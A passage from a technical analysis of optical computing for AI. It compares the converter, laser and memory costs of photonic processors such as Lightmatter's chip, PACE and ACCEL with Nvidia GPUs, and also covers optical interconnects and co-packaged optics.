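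McMahon is less optimistic and thinks optical processors will probably need N above 10,000 before they gain any advantage in speed or energy. The speed advantage is harder to achieve. An electronic chip performs more than a million 8-bit multiplications per nanosecond. A 64 by 64 mesh, the size of a leading commercial prototype when he wrote, does 4,096 per pass, so at one pass per nanosecond it is more than a hundred times slower. At that rate, a 1,000 by 1,000 mesh would roughly match one chip.

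### What each bit of precision costs

Conversion gets expensive quickly as numbers get longer. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review led by the same first author as *Lightening-Transformer*, model the power of a converter as

converter power = F × 2^b × f

where b is the number of bits, f is the number of conversions per second, and F is a constant that describes how good the converter is. Each extra bit doubles the power, because the converter has to tell apart twice as many levels. If the DAC above handles 8-bit numbers, F is about 14 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). The table shows the input converters of one 8 by 8 crossbar with 12 colours, running at 5 GHz.

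| Precision | One DAC | All 192 DACs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.1 milliwatts | 0.2 watts |
| 8 bits | 18 milliwatts | 3.4 watts |
| 12 bits | 290 milliwatts | 55 watts |
| 16 bits | 4.6 watts | 880 watts |

At 16 bits, the converters for one small grid would draw nearly as much power as an entire Nvidia B200. Going from 8 bits to 16 multiplies a converter's power by 256, but a digital multiplier's work by only about four. Lower precision helps optics. If models keep moving to 4-bit numbers, a converter will need a sixteenth of the power it needs at 8 bits, while a digital multiplier will still do about a quarter of the work.

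It is harder to use fewer bits for the outputs than for the inputs. Adding up twelve products of 8-bit numbers exactly takes about 20 bits, so an 8-bit ADC discards most of the answer's detail. Neural networks often still work well with this loss when they are used to answer questions, but much less often when they are being trained. McMahon puts the practical limit for any analogue computer at about 10 bits, which rules out a lot of training work.

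A faster clock doesn't help much either. Doubling the clock rate doubles both the converters' power and the amount of arithmetic done, so the energy per conversion stays the same. The only gain is that the constant power used by components such as the heaters and the laser on standby is spread over more work.

### Light, loss and noise

The review's formula for the laser is

laser power = 10^((S + L)/10) × 2^b ÷ (η × (1 − 10^(−E/10)))

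S is the signal the detector needs and L is the light lost on the way to it, both in decibels (10 decibels is a factor of ten, 3 decibels a factor of two). η is the fraction of the laser's electricity that becomes light. E is the ratio of the modulator's "on" brightness to its "off" brightness, also in decibels. Suppose a tenth of the light reaches the detector, the laser is 20% efficient, and "off" is a tenth as bright as "on". The laser then needs 10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9), or about 56 times the power it would need if nothing were lost. Each extra 3 decibels of loss doubles the power needed, and so does each extra bit.

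Loss of light is a serious obstacle for interferometer meshes. In an N by N mesh, light passes through about 2N interferometers in a row. If each lost only 2% of the light (0.1 decibels), a 64 by 64 mesh would need 19 times as much laser power to compensate. In a 1,000 by 1,000 mesh, only one part in 10²⁰ of the light would come out, and no laser could make up for that. Large meshes need either far better components or amplifiers along the way.

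Where loss is under control, the light is cheap. Light arrives as photons, and a detector that expects n of them typically counts about √n too many or too few. Telling 255 levels apart therefore takes around 255², or 65,000 photons. At the wavelengths used in telecommunications that is 8 femtojoules, or about 0.5 pJ with the 56-fold penalty, still only a third of the energy of one ADC conversion. The requirement applies to the whole sum, however many products it contains, so in a large enough matrix each multiplication needs less than one photon. (Where photon noise sets the limit, each extra bit takes four times as much light. The review's formula only doubles it, which fits a detector limited by its own electronics.)

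Imperfect components add errors that more light can't remove. To test how such errors affect a language model, Anderson and colleagues took dot products from a small one and computed them on an optical bench, with a display for the inputs and a panel of adjustable pixels for the parameters. The errors were 1–2% of the average output in the ordinary layers and about 6% in attention. They then simulated the whole model with errors of that size, and it predicted text almost as well as the error-free version. The bench was too small to run the model itself, and they averaged repeated runs to remove random noise, so the test is evidence about accuracy but not about speed.

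### How much room the parts take

Optical components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they handle. McMahon puts their highest density on a flat chip at about a million per square centimetre, compared with ten billion for transistors. The effective gap is narrower, because a digital multiplier needs many transistors and cooling limits a chip to switching perhaps 3% of its transistors at once. But the gap is still large for any design that keeps the whole model on the optical chip. Storing the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B, at one component each, would take seven square metres of chip, or about a hundred full wafers. A smaller machine has to reload its matrices from ordinary memory, so it hits the same memory wall as a GPU.

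A crossbar doesn't store the matrix, so its size depends on its electronics. *Green Light* (2026), a study of optical accelerators for small devices, lists a DAC of 0.011 square millimetres and an analogue photodetector of about 0.012. An 8 by 8 crossbar with 12 colours needs 192 DACs and 128 photodetectors, which together cover 3.6 square millimetres. It does 3.8 trillion multiply-adds per second, or about 1 trillion per square millimetre before counting the modulators. The H100 does about 1.2 trillion per square millimetre at 8 bits, counting the whole chip. An optical processor therefore doesn't save area, but it may still save money on silicon because it can use older, cheaper manufacturing processes.

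### The simulation that beat the B200

Most published efficiency figures for optical processors cover only the optical core. To compare complete systems, Zhu and colleagues used their simulator, SimPhony, which also counts converters, lasers, modulators and memory traffic. All three designs had eight cores, each 8 by 8 with 12 colours, working on 8-bit numbers at 5 GHz. The test had two parts of 2.1 million multiply-adds each: attention, in which both matrices change, and an ordinary layer with fixed parameters. The interferometer mesh can't do the attention part, so it was tested only on the ordinary layer.

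The crossbar was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. The mesh and the microring bank did worse, because conversion and reprogramming offset the energy the optics saved. When the researchers varied the set-up, larger cores and more colours of light improved efficiency, and a faster clock brought diminishing returns. Extra bits of precision raised energy use so steeply that the researchers call the effect a "precision wall". In every variation, converters and modulators used more energy than the laser or data movement.

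The crossbar's energy advantage over the B200 depends on the converters assumed in the model. With the *Lightening-Transformer* parts from the worked example, a single crossbar core would use about 1 pJ on conversion for each multiply-add. The B200 uses about 0.44 pJ in total, if its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, as on the H100. *Lightening-Transformer* reduces conversion energy by sending the light for one matrix to several cores and adding up results over several cycles before converting them. If all eight cores shared one matrix, conversion would fall to about 0.5 pJ. That is roughly level with the B200's total, so a clear advantage would require better converters.

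The simulated system is also small. Its eight cores do 31 trillion multiply-adds per second, about a seventieth of the B200's 8-bit speed. The test used only half a million input numbers, which fit in on-chip memory, so it doesn't show how the design would perform on a model that fills HBM.

Other designs have the same weak point. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) describes a simulated optical chip for recognising images, in which the ADCs use most of the energy. In *LightMat-HP* (2026), which combines optical and electronic circuits to handle longer numbers, the interface between them takes most of the area and power.

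Na, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons*, propose a chip that shares each DAC among far more multiply-adds. The chip, which nobody has built, has a grid of 2,048 by 3,072 light emitters, each facing a detector. One DAC drives each row or column, so 5,120 DACs serve 6.3 million multiply-adds per cycle, or about 1,200 each, compared with four each in the 8 by 8 crossbar. They project 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 74 TOPS/W, which implies a power draw of 170 watts. But the DACs need 5.12 trillion bytes per second from HBM, and reading that much takes about 140 watts at the paper's figure of 3.4 pJ per bit. So either memory uses most of the 170 watts, or the 74 TOPS/W figure excludes it.

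### Does the advantage grow with the model?

Anderson and colleagues made the most optimistic forecast. They modelled an optical processor that performs ten million multiplications per cycle at 10 GHz and keeps every parameter in place, with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs. They estimated that small models would use about as much energy on it as on a digital chip. The optical processor would be about 140 times as energy-efficient as an A100 for a model with 530 billion parameters, and about 8,500 times as efficient for a hypothetical model with four quadrillion. The advantage grows because larger models use wider matrices, so each conversion between digital and analog signals serves more multiplications. Attention reduces this advantage somewhat because it needs many conversions for little arithmetic.

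The condition that parameters stay in place is hard to meet. At ten million parameters per device, the 530-billion-parameter model would need 53,000 devices. A 2023 version of the paper assumes that holding one parameter takes 5.6 microwatts, or 3 megawatts for the whole model. A digital chip at 0.3 pJ per multiply-add would use about 0.16 joules per token. Unless the optical machine produced at least 19 million tokens per second, holding the parameters alone would use more energy per token than the digital chip's arithmetic. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example reached 14,200 tokens per second with a smaller model. Some optical materials hold a setting without power, which would eliminate this energy use, but they wear out and are slow to rewrite.

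The energy advantage of optical hardware of a fixed size shrinks as models grow. *ENLighten* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an optical accelerator's advantage over digital chips was about 30-fold for a very small image model but less than 10-fold for a medium-sized one. The accelerator has to cut a large matrix into tiles that fit its small cores, so the number of conversions per multiply-add stays the same while traffic to and from memory grows. This is compatible with the finding of Anderson and colleagues, who let the hardware grow along with the model. No one yet knows how to build optical hardware that large and fast.

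Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell (2023), in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators*, compared the converters that the forecast relies on with 96 published DACs and 647 published ADCs. The 100-fold advantage needs only converters that already exist. A more distant projection of an over 100,000-fold advantage needs converters that use 32 times less energy per bit. For ADCs, that is more than ten times better than the best published designs at any comparable speed. Meech and colleagues doubt that anyone can build them.

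Their doubt may prove too strong in the long run, since the best ADCs have become nearly a million times more efficient in 40 years, doubling in efficiency about every two years. But the most efficient ones are slow, and an optical processor needs fast ones.

Digital chips also keep improving, by about tenfold every seven years according to the 2023 version of *Optical Transformers*. If optical hardware took ten years to develop and did not improve in that time, a 140-fold lead would shrink to about fivefold. But optical hardware would improve somewhat, because better memory and converters help both kinds of machine.

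### Where optics has the best chance

McMahon advises designers not to "directly take on digital electronic processors at their own game". He expects optics to outperform electronics first where the data is already light, as with camera and microscope images or signals in optical fibres, because these tasks don't require converting electronic data into light. For instance, an optical processor could condense an image before a sensor digitises it.

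For tasks that start and end in electronics, he looks for problems with far more arithmetic than data. Meech and colleagues built an optical accelerator for Fourier transforms and convolutions, two operations common in signal and image processing, and measured how much of the running time of 27 programs those operations took up. Even if the accelerator did them instantly and moving data took no time, the median program would run only 1.9 times as fast. Two programs that did almost nothing else would run 45 and 159 times as fast. Matrix multiplication makes up much more of a neural network's work, so this result is stronger evidence against narrow accelerators than against optical AI.

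McMahon thinks the most promising near-term machine for AI would send light through open space instead of across a flat chip, which leaves room for many more beams. It would multiply a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix by a vector every nanosecond. That takes 100 million multiplications, about a hundred times as many as a leading electronic chip performs in that time. He says the components exist, but combining them would be a major engineering effort.

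Supplying data to such a machine fast enough would be difficult. With 8-bit numbers, its input and output vectors would total 20 trillion bytes per second, six times what an H100 reads from HBM. Each matrix holds 100 million parameters, and loading one at the H100's memory bandwidth would take 30 microseconds, long enough for the machine to process 30,000 vectors. It could use each matrix that many times in training, or when reading long prompts in large batches. But when generating text for 256 users, it would use each matrix for only a quarter of a microsecond and then wait 30 microseconds for the next one.

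## What have optical processors actually shown?

Nobody has built an optical machine of the size McMahon describes. The most capable optical processor so far, from the American company Lightmatter, multiplies 128 by 128 matrices and uses roughly as much energy per operation as a GPU from 2020. Other teams have announced efficiencies a hundred to several thousand times better than a GPU's, but those figures are either for machines that don't exist yet or based on a generous way of counting operations.

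### Lightmatter's processor

Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) introduced Lightmatter's processor in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* and wrote that no earlier optical chip had been precise enough for practical AI. Theirs ran ResNet (a standard image-recognition network), BERT (a 2018 language model from Google) and a program that learns to play Atari video games. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the networks ran without modification and came close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) reported that one small image network reached 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on Lightmatter's processor. They work for a competitor, Lightelligence, so they had little reason to exaggerate its accuracy.

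Lightmatter got this accuracy from imprecise analogue parts in two ways. The chip divides each block of numbers by the largest one before converting them, so (0.02, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.04, −1, 0.2) and uses the converter's full range. It also amplifies each result before measuring it. A sum of 128 products could lie anywhere between −128 and 128, but most sums are close to zero. An ADC with 256 levels would measure that range in steps of 1. If the chip amplifies the signal eightfold, the same ADC covers −16 to 16 in steps of an eighth and clips the few sums outside that range.

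The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in this 16-bit block format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The table compares this with the peak 16-bit speeds and maximum power of three Nvidia GPUs. The H100's figures come from Nvidia's datasheet, and the A100's come from *H100 white paper*, a summary of Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Operations per second | Power | TOPS/W at 16 bits |
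|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor (2025) | 65.5 × 10¹² | 80 W | 0.82 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 × 10¹² | 400 W | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 × 10¹² | 700 W | 1.41 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 × 10¹² | 1,000 W | 2.25 |

Lightmatter's efficiency may be higher than this. Its four cores have 65,536 cells, so the reported 65.5 trillion operations per second is exactly what they would deliver if each cell did one multiply-add per nanosecond. Nvidia counts a multiply-add as two operations. If Lightmatter counted it as one, its processor reaches 1.65 TOPS/W by Nvidia's count, slightly ahead of the H100 but behind the B200, the leading GPU when the paper came out. However, the GPUs' power includes their memory stacks, and Lightmatter's package appears to have none. The GPUs can also use 8-bit numbers, at which the H100 reaches 2.8 TOPS/W. Analogue arithmetic with a shared scale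 may be closer to that format than to true 16-bit arithmetic.

The heise online article *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reported an outside physicist's estimate that Lightmatter's processor was three times as fast as an A100 and as fast as an H100. Those ratios are consistent with the GPUs' 32-bit speeds, which are 19.5 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 67 trillion for the H100. At 16 bits, the A100 is nearly five times as fast as Lightmatter's processor and the H100 is fifteen times as fast. Those multiples would be about half as large if Lightmatter counted each multiply-add as one operation.

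The processor also needs a lot of silicon. Each of its four optical cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025), so together they cover about 1,400 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100. The package also contains 50 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. Many of these presumably control the optics, because temperature changes disturb optical parts and Lightmatter needed dedicated circuits to stabilise about a million such parts. The processor therefore has more than half as many transistors as the H100 but, even on the favourable count, 13% of its speed.

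Larger cores would do more arithmetic per conversion. The team told Dumé that the design could grow to 512 by 512 cells on one chip, which would do sixteen times as much arithmetic with four times as many conversions. If conversion took all the energy, efficiency would rise fourfold, to between 3.3 and 6.6 TOPS/W. The real gain would be smaller, since the power needed to stabilise the cells grows with their number. At the present density, such a core would cover 5,600 square millimetres, about seven times the area of the H100, so the cells would have to be much smaller. Lightmatter itself warns that data movement would limit efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy, and it now concentrates on optical links between chips.

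### Fast answers to small problems

Lightelligence described its own processor, PACE, in the same issue of *Nature*. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that PACE uses more than 16,000 optical components to multiply a 64 by 64 matrix by a vector up to a billion times per second. Each pass takes as little as 3 nanoseconds from start to finish. Liu and colleagues give PACE's average precision as 7.61 bits.

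PACE solved Ising problems rather than running a neural network. An Ising problem consists of many two-way switches and a weight for each pair that favors matching or differing. The aim is to find the settings that best satisfy these weights. PACE multiplies the current settings by the matrix of weights, compares each result with a threshold to get new settings, and repeats until the settings stop changing. Deliberately added noise keeps it from getting stuck on a poor answer.

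Dumé reports that PACE solves such a problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Two passes take longer than that, and the method usually needs many, so the time probably refers to one step of the loop. The advantage over GPUs is still plausible, because each step has to wait for the one before it and a 64 by 64 matrix uses only a tiny part of a GPU. In raw arithmetic, PACE does about 4 trillion multiply-adds per second, while an H100 GPU does about 1,000 trillion at 8 bits.

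A language model also works step by step, since each token depends on the earlier ones, but its matrices are far larger. A 64 by 64 device would need 17 million passes to use every parameter of Llama 3 70B once. At a billion passes per second, that would take 17 milliseconds per token, even if the device could load each new matrix instantly. This is three times as long as the eight-GPU server in the earlier example needed for a single user. PACE also takes single bits as inputs, so inputs with more bits would need more passes.

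University prototypes are smaller still. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) fitted an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs into a standard server rack and connected it to PyTorch, a common AI programming framework. MIT News' *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations* describes a chip that carries out all the key steps of a neural network with light, including the nonlinear ones that other designs leave to electronics. The Sydney prototype in Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* has its calculation built into the shape of the chip, which makes it compact but limits it to one task.

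*LightIN* reports 1.92 trillion operations per second and 1.875 pJ per multiply-add for its 4 by 4 chip, at a precision of about 6 bits. An H100 uses less energy, about 0.7 pJ for an 8-bit multiply-add. The reported speed also looks doubtful as a measure of useful work, and probably describes what the optics could carry. A 4 by 4 matrix needs only 16 multiply-adds, or 32 operations, so reaching that speed would take 60 billion passes per second, four times the rate of the converter in the earlier worked example.

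### Microsoft's analogue computer

Microsoft's researchers tried to avoid almost all conversion between analogue and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes their machine, in which 16 tiny LEDs shine on a panel of adjustable pixels that holds the parameters, and 16 detectors add up the light that comes through. Analogue circuits apply the nonlinear step and feed the result back to the LEDs. Each trip round this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The signal circulates until it settles, and the machine converts it into digital numbers only at that point.

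This design suits only a narrow range of models. Its loop works well for equilibrium models, which apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, and for certain optimisation problems.

Kalinin and colleagues' optical hardware holds 256 parameters at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. It classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images. A digital layer first reduced each 784-pixel picture to 16 numbers, and that layer has 12,544 parameters, 49 times the 256 in the optics. The optical loop still contributed to accuracy, since a purely linear model of the same size was less accurate. The team ran its larger problems, such as reconstructing a brain scan with more than 200,000 variables, only in simulation. No language model has run on the hardware, although the team discusses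 such models as a future use.

Their headline efficiency of 500 TOPS/W is also a projection. It is over a hundred times the 4.5 TOPS/W they give for the latest GPUs at 8 bits, and it assumes 25 modules that together hold 100 million parameters, run at 2 GHz and draw 800 watts. Such a machine would perform 400 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly 16 million times as many as the one they built, which performs about 26 billion.

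Even if someone builds the larger machine, the hundredfold figure overstates its advantage. An equilibrium model needs about nine passes round the loop to settle, so it does about nine times the arithmetic of an ordinary network of the same size. The ordinary network was only slightly less accurate on the picture tests. If a GPU ran that network, the optical machine's advantage would drop from 111-fold to about 12-fold. The projection also assumes that one module can handle both positive and negative parameters, whereas the existing machine uses a separate panel for each. If needing a second panel doubled the power use, the advantage would be about sixfold.

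### How to count an optical operation

Chips that compute by diffraction have produced the most striking efficiency figures. Light passes through a patterned layer, and each point of the layer spreads its light over many points beyond. Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023), in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, described ACCEL, a chip of this kind built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its patterned layer condenses an image optically, detectors convert the light into currents, and analogue circuits turn the currents into an answer. The team reported 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 74.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per watt, and 72 nanoseconds per image on small tasks such as recognising written characters and items of clothing.

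Yitong Chen, who led that work, also led the team behind LightGen, a 2025 chip that generates images and changes their style. According to Notebookcheck, the team reported that LightGen was over 100 times as fast as an A100. The chip still depends on external lasers and specialised manufacturing.

Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, object to the way researchers arrive at numbers like these. The critics include people who have built optical neural networks themselves. In 31 recent papers they found several ways of counting that make optics look better than it is:

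- Many teams count from the hardware. If light from every input pixel can reach every output pixel, they count each pair as a multiplication. A layer with 160,000 pixels on each side then does 25.6 billion multiplications per image, although its designer could choose only 160,000 settings and physics fixed the rest.
- Some count what a digital computer would need to simulate the light. This measures how complicated the physics is, which has little to do with how hard the task is.
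- Others count only the digital part of their system and treat the optics, including the conversions, as free.

Eleven of the papers report speed or efficiency per operation, using an operation count taken from the hardware, and seven count the optics as free. Ma and colleagues want researchers to replace only the optical part with ordinary digital networks of various sizes and find the smallest one that does the job equally well. They want researchers to credit the optics with that network's operations and to compare speed and energy per task. None of the 16 papers on computing, as opposed to sensing, had made this replacement.

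Ma and colleagues tried it on an optical image generator that other researchers had published with its code. In the generator, a digital network with 3.3 million parameters prepares a pattern, and one optical layer turns it into a picture of a handwritten digit. They scored the pictures by how far they differed statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better.

| What turned the pattern into a picture | Parameters in that part | Score |
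|---|---|---|
| Optical layer, simulated | 160,000 pixels | 92.9 |
| Single linear layer | 1.05 million | 109.6 |
| Small two-layer network | 526,000 | 91.0 |
| Small convolutional network | 75,000 | 35.7 |

The two-layer network matched the optics with about a million operations per picture, whereas the generator's developers had told *Nature*'s reviewers that simulating the light would take 58 million. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, did far better with fewer parameters than the optical layer has pixels. This is only one case, because few teams release enough code for outsiders to repeat the test. The comparison also favours optics, since the published score for the physical device was 131, though on a smaller sample of pictures.

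The same method gives much lower figures for ACCEL. At 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 72 nanoseconds per image comes to about 330 million operations for each image. Chen and colleagues found that LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, could match ACCEL's accuracy, and the standard version needs only about 0.8 million operations per image. If that is the right match, ACCEL is equivalent to a digital chip running at about 12 trillion operations per second, roughly 1/400 of the headline speed, and its efficiency falls from 74,800 TOPS/W to about 190.

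That is still about 40 times the figure that Kalinin and colleagues give for GPUs. ACCEL gets this advantage on a task where the input is already light, the kind McMahon recommends, so it is weak evidence about language models, which have to start from stored numbers. Chen and colleagues were more careful than most teams on the list, because they also published a count based on LeNet and measured time and energy per image against a GPU. LightGen's developers made a similar comparison with a digital image generator, but LightGen replaced the whole system and worked from different inputs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the optics.

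The objection matters less for Lightmatter and PACE, because both perform an ordinary matrix multiplication and a digital chip would need the same number of steps. Which digital chip they are compared with matters more. A review of optical hardware, *What is next for LLMs?*, finds that the best optical systems beat electronic ones on energy efficiency "by orders of magnitude". But its figure for an Nvidia GPU is 0.63 TOPS/W. That is less than half of the H100's efficiency at 16 bits and a seventh of the figure Kalinin and colleagues give for the latest GPUs at 8 bits.

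### Products on the way

Neurophos, an American start-up, projects that its optical processor will perform 470 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision, about nine times the peak speed Nvidia specifies for Rubin. It expects no product before 2028. Supplying data fast enough to keep the processor busy would be hard. In the earlier example of 256 users generating text, it would need about 1,600 trillion bytes per second from memory, even with all the data shortened to 4 bits, whereas a B200's memory delivers 8 trillion. Reading a 4,096-token prompt would require only about 29 trillion bytes per second, so the chip would be better suited to reading prompts than to generating text.

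In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a language model running on an AMD GPU and an optical chip. The optical chip handled Fourier transforms, which re-express a series of numbers as a sum of waves. Q.ANT gave no speed or energy figures to compare with an ordinary system, and it plans commercial machines for late 2027. Optics has less to gain from Fourier transforms than from multiplication by a full matrix, because each conversion between digital and optical signals replaces much less digital work. For a series of 1,024 numbers, the standard digital method for a Fourier transform needs about 50 operations per number, while multiplying by a full matrix takes about 2,000.

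Lightelligence has announced a second version of PACE, and in its launch notice the company attributes the field's slow scale-up to immature manufacturing and scarce packaging. Other companies building optical processors have so far announced little besides funding. Ma and colleagues report that Lumai has raised $10 million and Olix $250 million, and that investors had put more than $4 billion into optical computing companies by May 2026. Most of that went to firms that make optical links or work on both links and processors. Firms that build only processors had raised about $0.7 billion, excluding the quantum computing company Xanadu.

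### What the work costs

Live in the Future describes a study that used optics to help train a language model with more than a billion parameters, probably the largest model to have involved optical hardware. Training normally sends the model's error back through every layer, using matrices that change at each step. The researchers instead sent the error to each layer through a fixed random matrix. A material that scatters light can serve as such a matrix because its structure doesn't change. The optics handled only this part of the training, so the result doesn't show what a whole training run would cost on optical hardware.

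Lightmatter describes its processor as research and is not selling it, but we can calculate the price at which it would match a GPU. At the 26,000 dollars that Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in 2025, a buyer pays about 26 dollars for each trillion 16-bit operations per second. To match that rate, Lightmatter's processor would have to sell for about 1,700 dollars, or 3,400 if its makers counted multiply-adds as single operations. To match the newer GB200, it would have to sell for between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. That price would have to cover four large optical chips, control chips with 50 billion transistors, and a laser. The H100's price also includes 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so the optical processor would have to be cheaper still or come with memory.

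Peak speed would not show whether optical processors make computing cheaper either. A buyer would need to compare the cost per million tokens from a current large model, including the lasers, converters, memory and electricity, with the same figure for a GPU server. No optical demonstration has yet reported such a cost.

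## Can optics lower the cost of moving data instead?

Data that travels more than a few metres between AI chips already goes by light. The newest optical links use about a third of the energy of older ones, but they save the buyer of a cluster (thousands of AI chips with the servers and cables that join them) only a few per cent, because the network makes up about 15% of the cluster's cost. Light could matter more over short distances, where it might join more processors into one machine or give each more memory. Those gains are harder to estimate, and the hardware has hardly reached the market.

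### Why fast copper links are short

A copper link sends data as changes in voltage. The faster the voltage changes, the more of the signal the wire turns into heat, and this loss compounds with distance. If one metre lets a tenth of the signal through, two metres let through a hundredth. Engineers can compensate with stronger transmitters and with circuits that reconstruct a blurred signal, but both use energy. A faster link therefore has to be shorter or use more energy per bit.

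Copper reaches two metres at best when each lane (roughly, a pair of wires) carries 200 gigabits per second, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (2026). That is enough inside a rack, where Nvidia uses copper for NVLink, the network that connects the GPUs. From NVLink's first generation to its fifth, bandwidth per GPU rose more than 11-fold, almost entirely because each lane became ten times as fast. The number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36. Doubling lane speed again with the present signalling method would take more than 200 billion voltage changes per second, which Patel and colleagues expect to use too much power. For its Rubin chips, Nvidia instead doubled the bandwidth by sending data both ways through the same wires, which can be done only once.

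Switching light on and off faster hardly changes how it travels through a glass fibre, because the light wave oscillates about 200 trillion times per second whatever data it carries. The light loses less than half a decibel per kilometre, and many colours can share one fibre. Nearly all the energy goes into the circuits at the two ends, which turn electrical signals into light and back. An optical link therefore uses almost as much energy over one metre as over a hundred, so engineers use copper wherever it reaches. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on its fourth-generation TPU, puts the price of optical links at more than ten times that of electrical ones.

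### Moving the light closer to the chip

In most data centres, electrical signals are converted to light in a module that plugs into the front of a switch, the box that directs data between chips. Before reaching the module, the signal crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of copper inside the switch. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss over this distance at up to 22 decibels at 200 gigabits per second, which means less than 1% of the signal's power may arrive. A signal-processing chip in the module restores the signal and uses about half of the module's power.

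Co-packaged optics puts the conversion between electrical and optical signals in the same package as the switch chip. Signal loss falls to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40% of the power, and the chip that repairs the signal becomes unnecessary. As an intermediate step, some modules stay at the front of the switch but omit the repair chip. Another intermediate step, near-packaged optics, sits on a separate board beside the switch chip, where a technician can still replace it.

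The energy figures below count both ends of a link and come from power ratings and estimates that Patel and colleagues collected. An 800-gigabit module draws 15 to 17 watts, or about 20 pJ per bit at each end.

| Type of link | Copper the signal crosses | Energy per bit, both ends | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable inside a rack | up to 2 m | about 10 pJ | 7.2 Tbit/s per GPU |
| Pluggable optical modules | 15–30 cm | 38–43 pJ | 0.8–1.6 Tbit/s per module |
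| Optics packaged with a switch chip | a few centimetres | 10–14 pJ | 115 Tbit/s per switch |
| Celestial AI's optical chip, beside the processor | a few millimetres | about 3 pJ | 16 Tbit/s per chip |
| Lightmatter's Passage M1000, under the processor | almost none | – | 114 Tbit/s |

(Tbit/s stands for terabits, or trillions of bits, per second.) Co-packaged optics clearly beats pluggable modules, but it currently only matches copper over the distances copper can cover. The 3 pJ figure would beat both, but it is the company's own, for a product customers have yet to use in quantity.

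The percentage saved also shrinks when one counts more of the equipment. Meta measured 65% less power for the optics in a co-packaged switch from the chipmaker Broadcom, while Broadcom advertises a saving of 30–40% per bit, according to Converge Digest. The lower figure probably includes circuits that both designs need.

The main objection to co-packaged optics is that they are hard to repair. Andy Bechtolsheim, a founder of the network equipment maker Arista, argues that a technician can swap a pluggable module in seconds, whereas a failed co-packaged part may mean replacing an expensive switch. Meta's tests are encouraging because its 15 Broadcom switches averaged 2.6 million hours per device between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules. But the tests covered about eleven months in a laboratory, and a single unrepairable fault can disable 64 ports. Patel and colleagues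 want much larger field trials before anyone commits billions of dollars.

### Light under the processor

A chip's links to other chips, like its HBM, have to sit along its edges. Lightmatter's Passage M1000 removes this limit by placing the processors on top of a 4,000-square-millimetre slab of silicon that contains optical circuits. Data can leave from anywhere on a processor's underside, through 1,024 small transmitter-receivers that each run at 112 gigabits per second, for a total of 114 terabits per second.

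That is about 14 trillion bytes per second. The slab has room for about five chips the size of an H100, so each would get 2.9 trillion bytes per second, slightly less than the rate at which an H100 reads from its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A network this fast would let one processor use another's memory almost as if it were its own.

Heat is the obvious difficulty for the M1000, which writes data into light with microrings. A drift of 2°C is enough to shift an uncorrected ring away from the colour of light it is meant to work with, and these rings lie beneath a processor that gives off hundreds of watts. Lightmatter says the circuits controlling the rings' heaters can keep up with temperature changes of 2,000 degrees per second.

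### Google's mirrors

Google uses light differently, to change how its chips are wired together. It wanted its fourth-generation TPU machine to have four times as many chips as the previous one. Copper could connect the 64 chips in a rack, arranged as a 4 by 4 by 4 cube, but connecting the cubes required fibre. *TPU v4* describes the switch between the cubes, called Palomar, which tilts tiny mirrors to send light from one fibre into another.

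The light passes through the switch without becoming an electrical signal, so the switch needs none of the modules or processing chips that an electronic one does. But its mirrors take milliseconds to move, long enough for an H100 to perform a trillion operations, so it can't direct individual messages. Google instead uses it to connect racks and to route around those that fail. Sending light both ways through each fibre halves the number of ports and cables.

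Google's mirror switches have 136 ports. The quantum computing company PsiQuantum has made an on-chip optical switch that loses less light than rival designs, but the laboratory prototype has only eight ports (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). Although Google uses optical switches, Patel and colleagues describe it as the large cloud company most reluctant to adopt co-packaged optics, because it values reliability above speed.

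### What cheaper networking would save

Patel and colleagues estimate that networking makes up 15% of the cost of a large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips if the network has three layers of switches, and 18% if it has four. These shares exclude NVLink, which comes with the servers. Amdahl's law gives the buyer's maximum gain from a cheaper network, again assuming that FLOP per dollar otherwise doubles every 2.5 years.

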